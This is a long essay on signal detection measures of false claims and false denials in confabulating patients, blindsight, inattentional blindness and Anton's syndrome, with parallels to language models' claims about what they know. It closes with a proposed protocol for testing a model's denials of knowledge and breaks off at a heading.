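If a respondent says "yes" to every true item, *H* is 1 and z(*H*) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of true items, and does the same for false alarms and false items. But z(*H*) for a perfect score then depends on the number of true items: it is 1.98 for 20 hits out of 20 and 2.81 for 200 out of 200.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) ran into this problem when it tested whether models could tell "imagined" items from "perceived" ones. Almost every model recognised all the imagined items, so z(*H*) was about 2.75 for each of them. Only *F* could vary, so c became d′/2 − 2.75 and added no information beyond d′. The paper acknowledges that d′ can't measure discrimination here, but it still describes four results with c = 0 as unbiased. A nearly perfect score produces c = 0 automatically,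 because a respondent who makes no errors doesn't show which kind they would tend to make. Gondil's d′ for Llama calls for similar caution, since the reported values imply a hit rate of about 99%.

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for true and false items. Suppose that false items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and true items have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25. With a criterion at 0, d′ is 1.2, and with a criterion at 1.5, it is 1.5. A model that only became more cautious about saying yes would therefore appear to know more than before.

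Detecting the problem requires several pairs of *H* and *F*, usually from confidence ratings. The researcher plots z(*H*) against z(*F*), and the slope of the line is the standard deviation for false items divided by that for true items. A slope of 1 means they are equal. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that studies of human recognition memory typically find a slope of about 0.8. For models, the estimates are unstable. The same paper applied the method to confidence in right and wrong answers and found a slope of 0.78 for Llama-3-Base. Cacioli's later analysis of the same model's answers grouped the confidence values differently and corrected the marking, and found 1.18.

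Estimates of d′ and c are imprecise when there are too few items. With 100 true and 100 false items, the 95% margin of error on A's d′ of 1.28 is about ±0.4. With 20 of each, it is about ±0.9, which is too wide to tell a mediocre respondent from a very good one. The margins for c are half as large. Adding a new question helps more than rewording an existing one, because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree.

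Errors in marking can do as much harm as a small sample. Cacioli's original marking program missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed to recognise them inside longer sentences. In earlier versions of the paper, less accurate models had more informative confidence. After the correction, this pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on another.

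*Yes-or-no questions compared with forced choice.* In the simplest forced-choice test, respondents see a true item and a false one side by side and must pick the true one. They only compare the evidence for the two items, so their criterion for saying "yes" doesn't affect the result. The expected share of right answers is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For d′ = 1.28, this gives 82%. A and B were right only 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and even a respondent with the best single criterion would reach only 74%. A higher score in forced choice therefore doesn't mean the respondent knew more than their yes-or-no answers could show.

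The same holds for items that the respondent has already denied. If a researcher pairs each of the 50 true items that B denied with a random false one, B should pick the true item about 67% of the time, even if it hid nothing. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 scored 61% on multiple-choice questions about facts it said it did not know, which is likewise evidence that it had some information about them. That score alone does not show that GPT-5 could have answered any particular question reliably.

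## Confabulating patients and the bias towards yes

In the early 2000s, a neighbour found a 61-year-old man collapsed on the pavement. The man, whom his doctors call C, drank a bottle of whisky a day and had developed Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). In hospital, C told the staff that the year was 1976 and that he was 42. He wrongly thought he had met some of the doctors and medical students before. After about ten weeks on the ward, he said he had been there for two days.

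Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, reports that C's IQ had not fallen far, from an estimated 101 before his illness to 90. C got full marks on the facts of his childhood and none on those of recent years.

C was confabulating, and most of his false answers were claims. But he also said that he had not seen his brother for a long time, because his brother had emigrated. In fact, his brother visited him every week. C supported this false denial with an untrue explanation, much as ChatGPT attributed the news of Maduro's capture to misinformation.

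Many of C's false answers had once been true. He said he had been working as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had held 30 years earlier. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes this as the usual pattern. Most confabulations are plausible (fewer than 5% were bizarre in one study) and consist of habits or repeated events that the patient mistakes for one particular event. For example, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome told her doctor that her illness had begun with a sore throat that kept her away from school.

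Patients can also confabulate the reasons for a false "yes". *Disordered recognition memory recollective confabulation* (2023) describes a man, AKP, who thought during his first interview for a radio show that he had already been interviewed for it. He explained that the filing cabinets and the heater looked familiar and that the interviewer had asked the same questions before.

### Questions that healthy people can't answer

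The neurologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba developed the Confabulation Battery, a set of questions about a patient's life, their present situation and the wider world. It includes questions that healthy people normally answer with "I don't know", such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" and "Who was the President of Mexico in 1975?" The tester can count a definite answer to the March 13 question as a probable confabulation without checking what the patient did that day.

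The table gives Kopelman's results for C, for two healthy people of similar age, and for E, a patient with frontal lobe damage whom Kopelman describes as non-confabulating. Higher scores mean more confabulation.

| Type of question | One of C's false answers | C | E | Healthy (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about oneself | The hospital was his normal home | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Events in one's life | He had taken his girlfriend to his parents' house at Christmas | 11 | 0 | 0 |
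| Time and place | The year was 1976 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| General knowledge | Someone had assassinated Marilyn Monroe | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Events, "I don't know" expected | He had worked as an aircraft technician the year before | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| General knowledge, "I don't know" expected | Marilyn Monroe's father was a chauffeur | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Dalla Barba and Decaix (2009), in *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?*, report that confabulating patients, like healthy people, most often answer "I don't know" to questions that call for it. This counts against an old theory that patients invent answers to hide embarrassing gaps in their memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the idea to Karl Bonhoeffer, who wrote of a "confabulation of embarrassment" in 1901. If the theory were right, patients should invent an answer about 13 March 1985 as readily as they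 fill any other gap. Dalla Barba and Decaix present a patient called LM as an exception. Asked about that day, LM answered, "We spent the day at the Senart Forest," according to Boing Boing's *Rare form of amnesia involves inventing continuous stream of fictitious events* (2009).

C scored 5 on the unanswerable questions about events, and AB, an earlier patient of Kopelman's who also confabulated, scored 7.5. These scores seem to support the gap-filling theory, but only weakly, because the healthy average of 2 comes from just two people and E scored as high as C without confabulating about ordinary events. Raised scores may therefore be associated with frontal damage in general.

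C's answer about his job suggests another explanation. A question about the previous year could easily bring his old job to mind, while the date 13 March 1985 brings nothing to mind for most people. On this reading, C answered because he had something to say, whether or not it fitted the question, and not to cover up a gap. Patients like him could still say "I don't know" when nothing came to mind, as the participants in Glucksberg and McCloskey's experiments did. This explanation would reconcile C's score with Dalla Barba's finding, but one example can't establish it.

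The Battery is better at detecting false claims than false denials. A question such as "What did you do yesterday?" asks the patient to describe something, so a wrong answer usually adds an event that didn't happen, and the patient has little chance to deny one that did. Confabulation may look like a bias towards yes partly because clinicians ask this kind of question.

### Why patients accept false memories

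Memory loss alone is apparently not enough to cause confabulation. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, is essential for forming memories of events. Dalla Barba and La Corte maintain that patients whose hippocampus is completely destroyed on both sides have severe amnesia but do not confabulate. These patients have no memory to misplace when asked about last night's dinner. Armin Schnider, a neurologist in Geneva, disputes this and reports confabulation in patients with very extensive damage to the hippocampus. All three agree that many amnesic patients do not confabulate, so explaining confabulation requires identifying what else has gone wrong in those who do.

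In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013), Schnider argues that confabulating patients cannot filter out memories that have nothing to do with the present. One patient in the paper, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after a brain haemorrhage, believed that she worked there and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients of her own.

Schnider tests the filter with a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once. Patients must say "yes" whenever a picture has already appeared in the series. In the first run, any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. The second run uses the same pictures, so they all look familiar, and patients must tell whether each one has already appeared in *this* run. Healthy people do this with little effort, and amnesic patients who don't confabulate do as well as they did in the first run. Confabulating patients give many more false "yes"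 answers, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes between runs.

The size of this increase was closely related to how confused the patients were about the date, the place and their situation. Patients who recovered the ability to reject the familiar pictures also stopped confabulating. Schnider attributes the filter to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes. He concludes from recordings of brain activity in healthy people that the filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, before the person has recognised what the memory is.

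Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in so short a time. This objection doesn't apply to Schnider's theory, in which the filter doesn't examine a memory's content. They also point out that the test covers minutes, while patients confabulate about events from long before. This criticism is fairer, although the link with recovery suggests that the test measures something relevant to everyday confabulation.

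The psychologists Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa attribute confabulation to faulty monitoring. In their account, people remember by searching their memory and checking what they find. Part of the check is a quick "feeling of rightness", a sense that the memory fits the question. If damage to the frontal lobes makes this feeling unreliable and weakens the slower checks, a person will accept the first thing that comes to mind as a true memory. C's answers fit this account, as does his poor performance on tests of planning and flexible thinking. But Dalla Barba and La Corte cite patients who confabulate without such general difficulties, and others who have the difficulties and don't confabulate. This is stronger evidence against a general failure of planning and control as the cause than against a fault in one specific check.

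Both checks may exist. Schnider reports that recognising a picture as merely similar to an earlier one also produces an electrical signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with the opposite polarity to the filtering signal. One process could test whether a memory matches the past, and the other whether it concerns the present.

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that confabulating patients confuse what they have imagined with what they have experienced. When Johnson and colleagues tested how well patients could identify the source of their memories, a confabulating patient did badly, but so did patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. Poor source monitoring may contribute to confabulation, but it can't be the whole cause.

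Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues emphasise motivation, because confabulations often make a patient's situation seem better than it is. C's belief that he was 42, employed and recently married was more pleasant than the truth, but it had also been roughly true decades earlier, so we can't tell whether it came from a wish or an old memory. His brother's supposed emigration does not sound like wishful thinking. Dalla Barba and La Corte accept that motives matter in some patients, but note that others confabulate about unpleasant events.

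Dalla Barba and La Corte have a rival theory, that patients mistake repeated events for unique ones. In a supporting experiment, confabulating patients mistook items they had studied four times for items they had studied once, and other amnesic patients did not. Schnider's evidence is stronger on one point, because he also used his test to follow individual patients as they recovered. None of these experiments rules out that different patients confabulate for different reasons.

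### How people judge where a memory came from

Source monitoring can go wrong in healthy people too. According to the *source monitoring framework* of Johnson and colleagues, people infer where a memory came from based on what the memory is like, because memories carry no label of their source. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it will probably attribute it to the radio rather than to television.

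Reality monitoring uses the same kind of inference. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of place and time, while memories of one's own thoughts contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. People weigh these features quickly and may then reason about the result, as when a train ticket in a coat pocket makes a remembered journey more credible. The features can mislead people, who are more likely to say later that they heard a speaker say certain words if they imagined them in that speaker's voice rather than their own.

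An *externalising error* is mistaking one's own thought for something from outside. If a man says "You told me that" about something he thought of himself, he makes a false claim about the other person and also falsely denies that the idea was his.

Johnson and Raye explain some of these errors by the *it had to be you* effect, a form of the lack-of-knowledge inference. People assume they would remember having produced a word or an idea, so when they don't, they conclude that it came from someone else. This conclusion can often be wrong. Suppose half of the phrases in a test are a person's own, and she remembers producing 60% of those and never falsely remembers producing the others. Then 29% of the phrases she doesn't remember producing are hers.

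Garrison and colleagues looked for externalising errors in 45 healthy adults. Participants studied familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes they saw or heard both words, and sometimes they supplied the second word themselves. They later said whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it or not met the pair before. They were more likely to answer "perceived" when wrong about a word they had supplied than to answer "imagined" when wrong about a word they had perceived. This imbalance was about the same for spoken and written words, and whether participants had said the words aloud or only thought them.

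The counting method may exaggerate the imbalance. Participants recognised the words they had supplied better than the others (90% against 83%, after a correction for false alarms), so they answered "new" less often for those words. This alone raises the externalising share of the remaining errors. The measure also leaves out some false denials, because a participant who answers "new" to a word they supplied denies authorship too.

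### How strong the bias towards yes is

Doctors often test recognition by reading a patient a list of words and later asking which words in a longer list are familiar. In *Verbal Encoding Deficits Impact Recognition Memory in Atypical "Non-Amnestic" Alzheimer's Disease*, Putcha, Carvalho and colleagues (2022) gave such a test to 14 patients with amnestic Alzheimer's disease, the common form in which memory loss is the main symptom. On average, these patients were poor at telling old words from new ones (d′ = 1.3, where a perfect score was 3.5) and tended to answer yes (c = −0.3). The 23 patients with rarer forms of the disease, which mainly affect vision or language, told the words apart better (d′ = 1.9) and showed little bias (c close to 0).

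With only 14 patients, the margin of error on the bias is about ±0.35, so the average alone is weak evidence of a bias. The difference in bias between the two groups was also not statistically significant (p = 0.10). However, the amnestic patients had a significantly higher rate of false alarms than of misses.

Flanagan, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *False Recognition in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer's Disease*, tested 61 healthy people, 77 with Alzheimer's disease and 39 with behavioural frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the frontal lobes and makes many patients impulsive. The test contained 15 words from the list and 35 others. On average, both groups of patients accepted about 12.5 of the 35 words that weren't on the list, while the healthy people accepted 1.9.

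In the table, d′ and c for Flanagan and colleagues' groups come from applying the standard formulas to the group averages, and the percentages for Putcha and colleagues' patients come from the reported d′ and c. These conversions are rough because patients in the same group differed widely.

| Group | "Yes" to words from the list | "Yes" to other words | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnestic Alzheimer's (Putcha and colleagues) | 83% | 36% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
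| Alzheimer's (Flanagan and colleagues) | 70% | 36% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Frontotemporal dementia (Flanagan and colleagues) | 79% | 36% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Healthy (Flanagan and colleagues) | 91% | 5% | 2.9 | +0.1 |

All three groups of patients accepted about 36% of the wrong words, but their estimated biases ranged from moderately liberal to almost none. Someone who saw only these false alarms would think the groups were equally biased.

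Poor memory also makes a low criterion reasonable. The healthy people's criterion lay about 1.6 units above the peak for wrong words. If Flanagan and colleagues' Alzheimer's patients had used the same criterion, they would have recognised only about 23% of the words from the list. To recognise many more, they have to accept weaker evidence, which also causes many false alarms.

Flanagan and colleagues expected false alarms to result from amnesia in Alzheimer's disease and from disinhibition, a failure to hold back responses, in frontotemporal dementia. They measured disinhibition by asking patients to complete sentences with words that made no sense. Patients who failed to suppress the obvious word also made more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.65 in frontotemporal dementia and 0.42 in Alzheimer's disease. Brain scans showed overlapping areas of damage. The researchers could not separate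 the effects of amnesia and disinhibition in either disease.

Their main score, hits minus false alarms, made the separation harder. A patient who said "no" to all 50 words would score 0 and one who said "yes" to all 50 would score −20, although neither would have shown any memory of the list. Also, 15 of the 35 wrong words came from a second list that the patients had heard during the test. A patient who said "yes" to one of these may have made a source error, remembering the word but not which list it came from.

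A readiness to say "yes" in such tests differs from confabulation. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes confabulation as rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia, but Flanagan and colleagues found almost equal numbers of false alarms in the two diseases.

People with frontal lobe damage and some healthy older people also tend to "recognise" strangers' faces. Rapcsak and Edmonds (2011), in *The Executive Control of Face Memory*, argue that both groups still sense whether a face is familiar but have trouble recalling where they know it from, so they rely too heavily on familiarity. The errors occur mostly when a face doesn't bring a particular person to mind. Here too, poor source memory occurs together with being too willing to say "yes", and a count of false recognitions can't show how much each contributes.

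### Confident errors in schizophrenia

Research on schizophrenia adds evidence about confidence and about both false "no" and false "yes" answers. *The Importance of Metamemory Functioning to the Pathogenesis of Psychosis* (Eisenacher and Zink, 2017) reviews studies in which people took a memory test and rated their confidence in each answer. Healthy people are usually much surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. In most of the studies, this gap was smaller in patients with schizophrenia, who were unusually sure of their errors.

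Steffen Moritz and colleagues found this excessive confidence for both kinds of error in a study of 30 patients and 17 healthy people. In another study, with 20 patients and 20 healthy people, they found it only when participants wrongly said that they had not seen a word. Bhatt and colleagues found that 13 patients with delusions gave more false "no" answers with high confidence than 12 patients without delusions. However, 19 patients and 19 healthy people showed no difference in confidence on a general-knowledge test. Overconfidence was supposed to help explain delusions, but most of the studies found no link between it and their severity.

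Poor memory may produce part of the effect, because the gap in confidence also depends on how hard the test is for the person. Hoven, Lebreton and colleagues (2019) warn of this problem in *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* and mark many of the schizophrenia studies, including Bhatt's, as not controlling for difficulty. One study that they rate as well controlled, which used a visual task and meta-d′, still found that confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well in 41 patients in a first episode of psychosis than in 21 healthy people.

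### Whether the comparison with models holds

C named Jimmy Carter as the current US president about twenty years after Carter had left office. A chatbot with old training data might make a similar mistake because it never had the later information, whereas C had lived through the later presidencies and had lost his memories of them or could no longer use them. The main objection to learning about models from patients is that patients have lived memories and damaged brains, while models have parameters that developers fitted to text.

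The objection is strongest against the explanations. Schnider's filter separates the present from a remembered past, and a model has not lived through either. Source monitoring in people depends on sensory detail and traces of mental effort, whereas a chatbot receives the user's words and its own earlier words as the same kind of token, usually with markers showing whose turn is whose. Doctors can also compare C with healthy people, but there is no healthy model to compare a chatbot with.

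Calling both "confabulation" can hide these differences. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, researchers judged that 84 of 90 chatbot answers about sedation contained "minor confabulations". Most of these were simplified or incomplete statements, which have little in common with C's account of his brother.

The measures can be applied to language models even if the causes of confabulation in patients cannot. Calculating d′ and c requires only true items, false items and yes-or-no answers, which can come from a patient, a radiologist or a program. *Stranger than Fiction* similarly defines confabulation in healthy people by features of the claims themselves, such as how well they fit the evidence, rather than by brain damage.

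*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can happen to be accurate. Counting false answers would miss such cases, so researchers also have to ask whether the speaker had grounds for the answer.

The patients' results also don't predict which way a model will err. A liberal bias in Alzheimer's disease is no reason to expect one in ChatGPT, whose answer about Maduro was a false "no", and a treatment that reduces confabulation in patients may have no counterpart in training. But researchers can borrow the design of the tests. A model asked what an obscure clerk ate for lunch on 13 March 1985 should say that it doesn't know, and a researcher can mark the answer without knowing what the clerk ate.

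## People who deny what they have registered

Unlike confabulating patients, who mostly err by saying yes, some people say "no" to things their brains have demonstrably registered. One of the most studied is a man researchers call G.Y. When he was eight, a road accident led to the loss of almost all the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain. Signals from the eyes reach the rest of the cortex mainly through this area, and each side handles the opposite half of the field of view. G.Y. later told an interviewer that he had lost "all the vision to my right" and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts.

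G.Y. usually says no when a researcher flashes a light in the blind half of his visual field and asks whether he sees it. But when he has to choose between two answers, such as which way a spot moved, he is right far more often than chance, and in some tests of movement he is almost always right. This ability to locate or tell apart things that one denies seeing is called *blindsight*.

*The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) sets out two rival explanations. Either the patients process what is in front of them without any conscious experience of it, or they have faint, abnormal experiences and a very conservative criterion for reporting them. The dispute matters for coding the answers, because "There was no light" is false whenever there was a light, while "I saw no light" is false only if G.Y. had some experience of it.

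### G.Y.'s criterion

Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, measured G.Y.'s bias (c) separately from his discrimination, and Phillips gives the figures in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. When G.Y. answered yes or no, c was about 2, an extreme bias towards no. When he had to pick which of two intervals contained the target, c was about 0. When he had to say "yes" if he saw a target and otherwise guess whether there had been one, c was also about 0, so the invitation to guess was enough to remove the bias.

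If d′ is 2, a person with c = 2 says "yes" to 16% of the targets and almost never when there is no target. With c = 0, the same person says "yes" to 84% of the targets and 16% of the empty trials. A doctor who used only the first test would conclude that the person was nearly blind.

A bias of this kind can make healthy people look like blindsight patients. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, disrupted volunteers' visual cortex with magnetic pulses just after showing them a faint bar. In three experiments, the volunteers showed the pattern that earlier studies had called blindsight, but d′ was no higher in forced choice than in yes-or-no answers. These experiments don't show that bias explains G.Y.'s case.

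### Evidence that bias is not the whole explanation

If G.Y. differed from other people only in his criterion, his d′ should be the same in both kinds of test, after correcting for forced choice being easier. It was the same for moving targets, but for static targets *Blindsight and visual awareness* reports a higher d′ in forced choice. *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997) had already found this difference in a patient but not in healthy people. G.Y. seems to have had information about static targets that he could use to choose between two intervals but not to say whether a target was there.

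Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap after removing the left primary visual cortex from two macaques. When the monkeys had to look towards one of two places where a target might be, they chose correctly 94% and 92% of the time. In another task, they could also keep their eyes still to indicate that there was no target. They then looked at the target on only 51% and 58% of the trials that had one, compared with the 88% and 85% predicted from their forced choices. A bias towards "no" can't explain the gap, because when half the trials had a target, the monkeys if anything leaned towards "yes". But they kept still to earn juice, which is not the same as reporting that they saw nothing.

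Phillips defends the bias explanation with a suggestion that Azzopardi and Cowey made in later work, that G.Y.'s criterion for static targets may be unstable. If the criterion varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the measured value in a yes-or-no test is

apparent d′ = d′ / √(1 + *s*²).

With a true d′ of 2 and *s* = 1, the test gives 1.41. Forced choice doesn't depend on the criterion, so it still gives the full value. The order of G.Y.'s answers provides some evidence for this instability. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that one must still explain why the criterion would be unstable for static targets and not for moving ones. They suggest that G.Y. couldn't settle on a criterion because he had no conscious experience of the static targets on which to base it.

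Their other main evidence comes from an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the images in G.Y.'s good half until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good half and 3% in the blind half. Phillips answers that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, and be right as often as anyone else, without seeing the light as red. G.Y. could likewise be using a faint impression that he wouldn't call seeing.

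G.Y. also bet on his answers in that experiment, and he placed high bets as often in his blind half as in his sighted half. General timidity is therefore an unlikely cause of his denials. He knew that he was doing well overall in the blind half, but his high bets there were a poorer guide to which answers were right.

There is good evidence for a strong bias, and both sides accept it. The case that bias accounts for everything is weaker, especially for static targets, and much of the evidence on either side comes from studies of one man. *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998) also supports Phillips, reporting that G.Y.'s ability to tell stimuli apart was correlated with his awareness of them.

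### Healthy people who noticed nothing

Healthy people can also fail to report something in plain view. In one experiment, viewers counted basketball passes in a film, and about half did not report a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the game. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness* and have usually believed people who say they noticed nothing.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on about 25,000 people recruited online. Some participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a coloured line also appeared for a fifth of a second. Others counted how often moving squares bounced off the sides of a box, and on the third trial an extra shape crossed the screen for five seconds. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything that was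 not there before. In three of the five experiments, they also asked some people who had been shown nothing extra, which gave them the false-alarm rate they needed to calculate bias.

An object is unexpected only once, so each person could give only one answer. Nartker and colleagues therefore pooled the answers as if one person had given them all. The last two columns of the table give d′ for the follow-up questions among people who had been shown the object and said "no". The 11% in the first row follows from the reported d′ and c.

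| Unexpected object | People shown it | Said "no" | Said "yes" when shown nothing extra | c | d′ for its colour | d′ for its shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue line | 844 | 28% | 11% | +0.31 | 0.38 | Not asked |
| Black or white shape | 977 | 57% | 6% | +0.85 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Orange or green shape | 8,069 | 29% | 7% | +0.45 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Participants were biased towards answering "no" in all three experiments. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted what they saw, feared that they couldn't describe it, or worried that a "yes" would make them seem inattentive to their task. The earlier trials had also given them no reason to expect anything unusual.

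In the largest experiment, participants missed the object 29% of the time and reported a non-existent object 7% of the time. An unbiased respondent with the same d′ would have made each error 16% of the time. On this estimate, the bias produced a little under half of the false denials.

The people who said "no" had some information about the object, but usually not much. In the first, smaller experiment, 107 people denied noticing a red line, and 64% of them then picked the side it had been on. In the largest experiment, d′ values of 0.12 and 0.23 correspond to about 52% correct answers about colour and 55% about shape, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better than chance at saying which side the object had appeared on. Nartker and colleagues conclude that inattention weakens perception without abolishing it. Their results support this for the group as a whole, but the weakening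 was severe.

The much higher figure for black and white shapes is probably misleading. People counting white squares were more likely to notice a white shape than a black one, so someone who had noticed nothing could infer that the object was probably black. This is the lack-of-knowledge inference again, and it gives right answers without any memory of the object. Of the people counting white squares, 84% answered "black". With orange and green shapes, which people noticed about equally often, the advantage on colour almost disappeared.

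### Confident denials

In another of the experiments, people rated how sure they were of their yes or no, from 0 to 3, before choosing which side a red line had been on. Of the 5,296 participants, 1,634 said they had noticed nothing. Among these, the 204 who gave the highest rating chose the correct side more often than chance (d′ = 0.34, or about 60% right), but the 601 who gave the next rating did not (d′ = 0.05, or about 51%). One might have expected the surest people to have had the least information.

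Nartker and colleagues report that confidence predicted accuracy across the full range, from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". The order of these two groups doesn't fit that pattern, but their margins of error overlap, so the difference between them may be due to chance. In either case, a confident "no" doesn't justify skipping the next question.

These results do not show which individuals had seen the line, because anyone can pick the right side by luck, and someone who picked the wrong side may have seen something and misjudged it. The results also do not prove that anyone was conscious of the line while denying it. Nartker and colleagues favour that interpretation but call it tentative.

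### Anton's syndrome and its inverse

Some blind patients make the opposite error and insist that they can see. In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain causes blindness, and the patient is unaware of the blindness or denies it. *Facial blindsight* describes A.M., a 67-year-old man who, after a stroke, could not detect a hand or a light anywhere in his field of view. He denied any trouble with his eyesight. When he heard someone nearby, he described the person as wearing red clothes and a green hat.

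Doctors call A.M.'s condition "denial of blindness", but it counts here as a false claim because it amounts to saying "I can see". Patients who insist that a paralysed arm can move also make a false claim about an ability. *Imagery without perception* suggests how a blind person might come to believe they can see. One blind patient's supposed sights could often be traced to sounds and touches that she had turned into mental pictures. She may have mistaken these pictures for real sights, which would be an externalising error.

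Anton's syndrome is rare. Radiopaedia's *Anton-Babinski syndrome* reports 28 documented cases between 1965 and 2016. Only a few case reports describe its inverse, in which patients with working eyesight insist that they are blind.

*Inverse Anton syndrome* (2019) describes a 66-year-old man who reported sudden, total blindness. His measured eyesight was 6/48 in the left eye and 6/12 in the right, meaning his right eye could make out at 6 metres what a person with normal sight can at 12. He insisted he couldn't see but did not ask for help. Brain scans showed damage in the area of the left middle cerebral artery, and he had signs of problems in the parietal lobe, which is important for attention.

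The 46-year-old man in Chinweuba and Knynenburg's *"I Cannot See"; Inverse Anton's Syndrome* (2025) walked about unaided and filled in questionnaires while saying he was blind. His brain scan was normal. When he first complained of episodes of blindness, at 21, he was diagnosed with delusional disorder and recovered on an antipsychotic drug. The same drug did not help the second time. Chinweuba and Knynenburg call the syndrome "scantily described" and its cause unclear. Since one man had a brain injury and the other a psychiatric history, they may not have had the same condition. Their cases show that such denials occur but can't establish a mechanism.

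A patient who claims to see can also register things without knowing it. *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a 69-year-old man who was blind in the upper part of his field of view and denied any visual problem. He could not respond deliberately to images there, yet he reacted faster to an image in the lower part when an identical one had first appeared in the blind part. This information appeared only in his reaction times, and asking him to guess or choose between options would not have revealed it.

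### "I guessed" and "I don't know"

Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested S.L., a woman who had lost her left primary visual cortex to a stroke. On each trial she chose between two answers, such as red or green, and then said whether she had seen the feature or guessed. She said "guessed" on 99% of the colour trials, and 60% of those answers were right.

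"I guessed" is an abstention about the colour, even though an answer comes with it. If S.L. knew the colour on some trials and had no idea on the rest, she must have known it on about 20% and guessed correctly on half of the other 80%, which gives the total of 60%. About a fifth of her abstentions would then have been unneeded. If she instead had a little evidence on every trial, none was clearly unneeded, because she could never have been sure of an answer.

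In a second experiment, S.L. could also report a "brief glimpse" or an almost clear experience. She now did better than chance only when she reported some awareness. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that her apparent blindsight was weak conscious vision, which had been hidden because she could answer only "seen" or "guessed". Michel and Lau object that S.L. performed at chance in four of the five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time. The conclusion therefore rests on her success in only one task.

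The wording of the options can matter as much as their number. Derrien and colleagues describe a study that let patients say "I felt something" as well as "I saw something". Half of the patients accurately reported feeling that something was there, although they scored at chance in forced choice. The researchers call this *blindsense*, and it remains disputed.

Frequent "don't know" answers raise the same question outside the study of vision. Psychiatrists have traditionally associated these answers with depression in older patients, and near misses with dementia. But the frequency of "don't know" answers alone is a weak basis for telling the two conditions apart. A depressed patient may say "I don't know" because they won't risk giving an answer they know, while a patient with dementia may say it because they have lost the answer. Offering both patients several possible answers would help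 distinguish them, because only the depressed patient should reliably choose the right one. Similarly, a depressed patient who fails to recognise many words from a list may have a conservative criterion rather than a poor memory.

### What to ask after a "no"

A researcher who gets a "no" should first ask how confident the respondent is, before asking any question that gives away the answer, such as which side the line was on. The researcher can then ask for a guess about whether the thing was there, as Azzopardi and Cowey did with G.Y. If guessing produces many more right answers without a matching rise in false alarms, the respondent had information that the first answer did not express. If both rise together, the respondent may only have lowered the criterion for saying "yes".

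The last question is a forced choice about a detail. Its options should be equally attractive to someone who knows nothing, and researchers can check this by asking people who never saw the object. In the experiment with red and blue lines, 78% of the people who had seen no line guessed "blue", so a correct answer of "blue" was weak evidence that someone had registered the line. Language models also sometimes choose correctly after saying that they don't know, and the same check applies to them.

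One forced choice reveals almost nothing, so the researcher needs many, from one respondent or a group. A score well above chance shows that the respondents had registered something. So does a score well below chance, because being wrong that consistently requires information about the right answer.

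## Testing what a model says it knows

A researcher can test a language model's denials of knowledge much as Azzopardi and Cowey tested G.Y., by first asking the model whether it knows an answer and then making it guess. The researcher needs questions with known answers, some about facts from before the model's knowledge cutoff and some about facts from after it. The earlier questions can show that a model denies knowing things it knows, and the later ones that it claims to know things it can't.

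For each fact, the researcher asks three questions in separate conversations, so that no reply can influence another:

1. "What was US inflation in June 2023? You may say that you don't know."
2. "Do you know what US inflation was in June 2023?"
3. "Which of these was US inflation in June 2023: 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% or 3.4%?"

If the model answers "yes" to the second question but gives a wrong figure, it has falsely claimed to know. If it answers "no", its choices in the third question can still show that it has some information, as G.Y.'s did. If it also does well on facts from after its training cutoff, the options are probably helping it guess.

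### FinDendro

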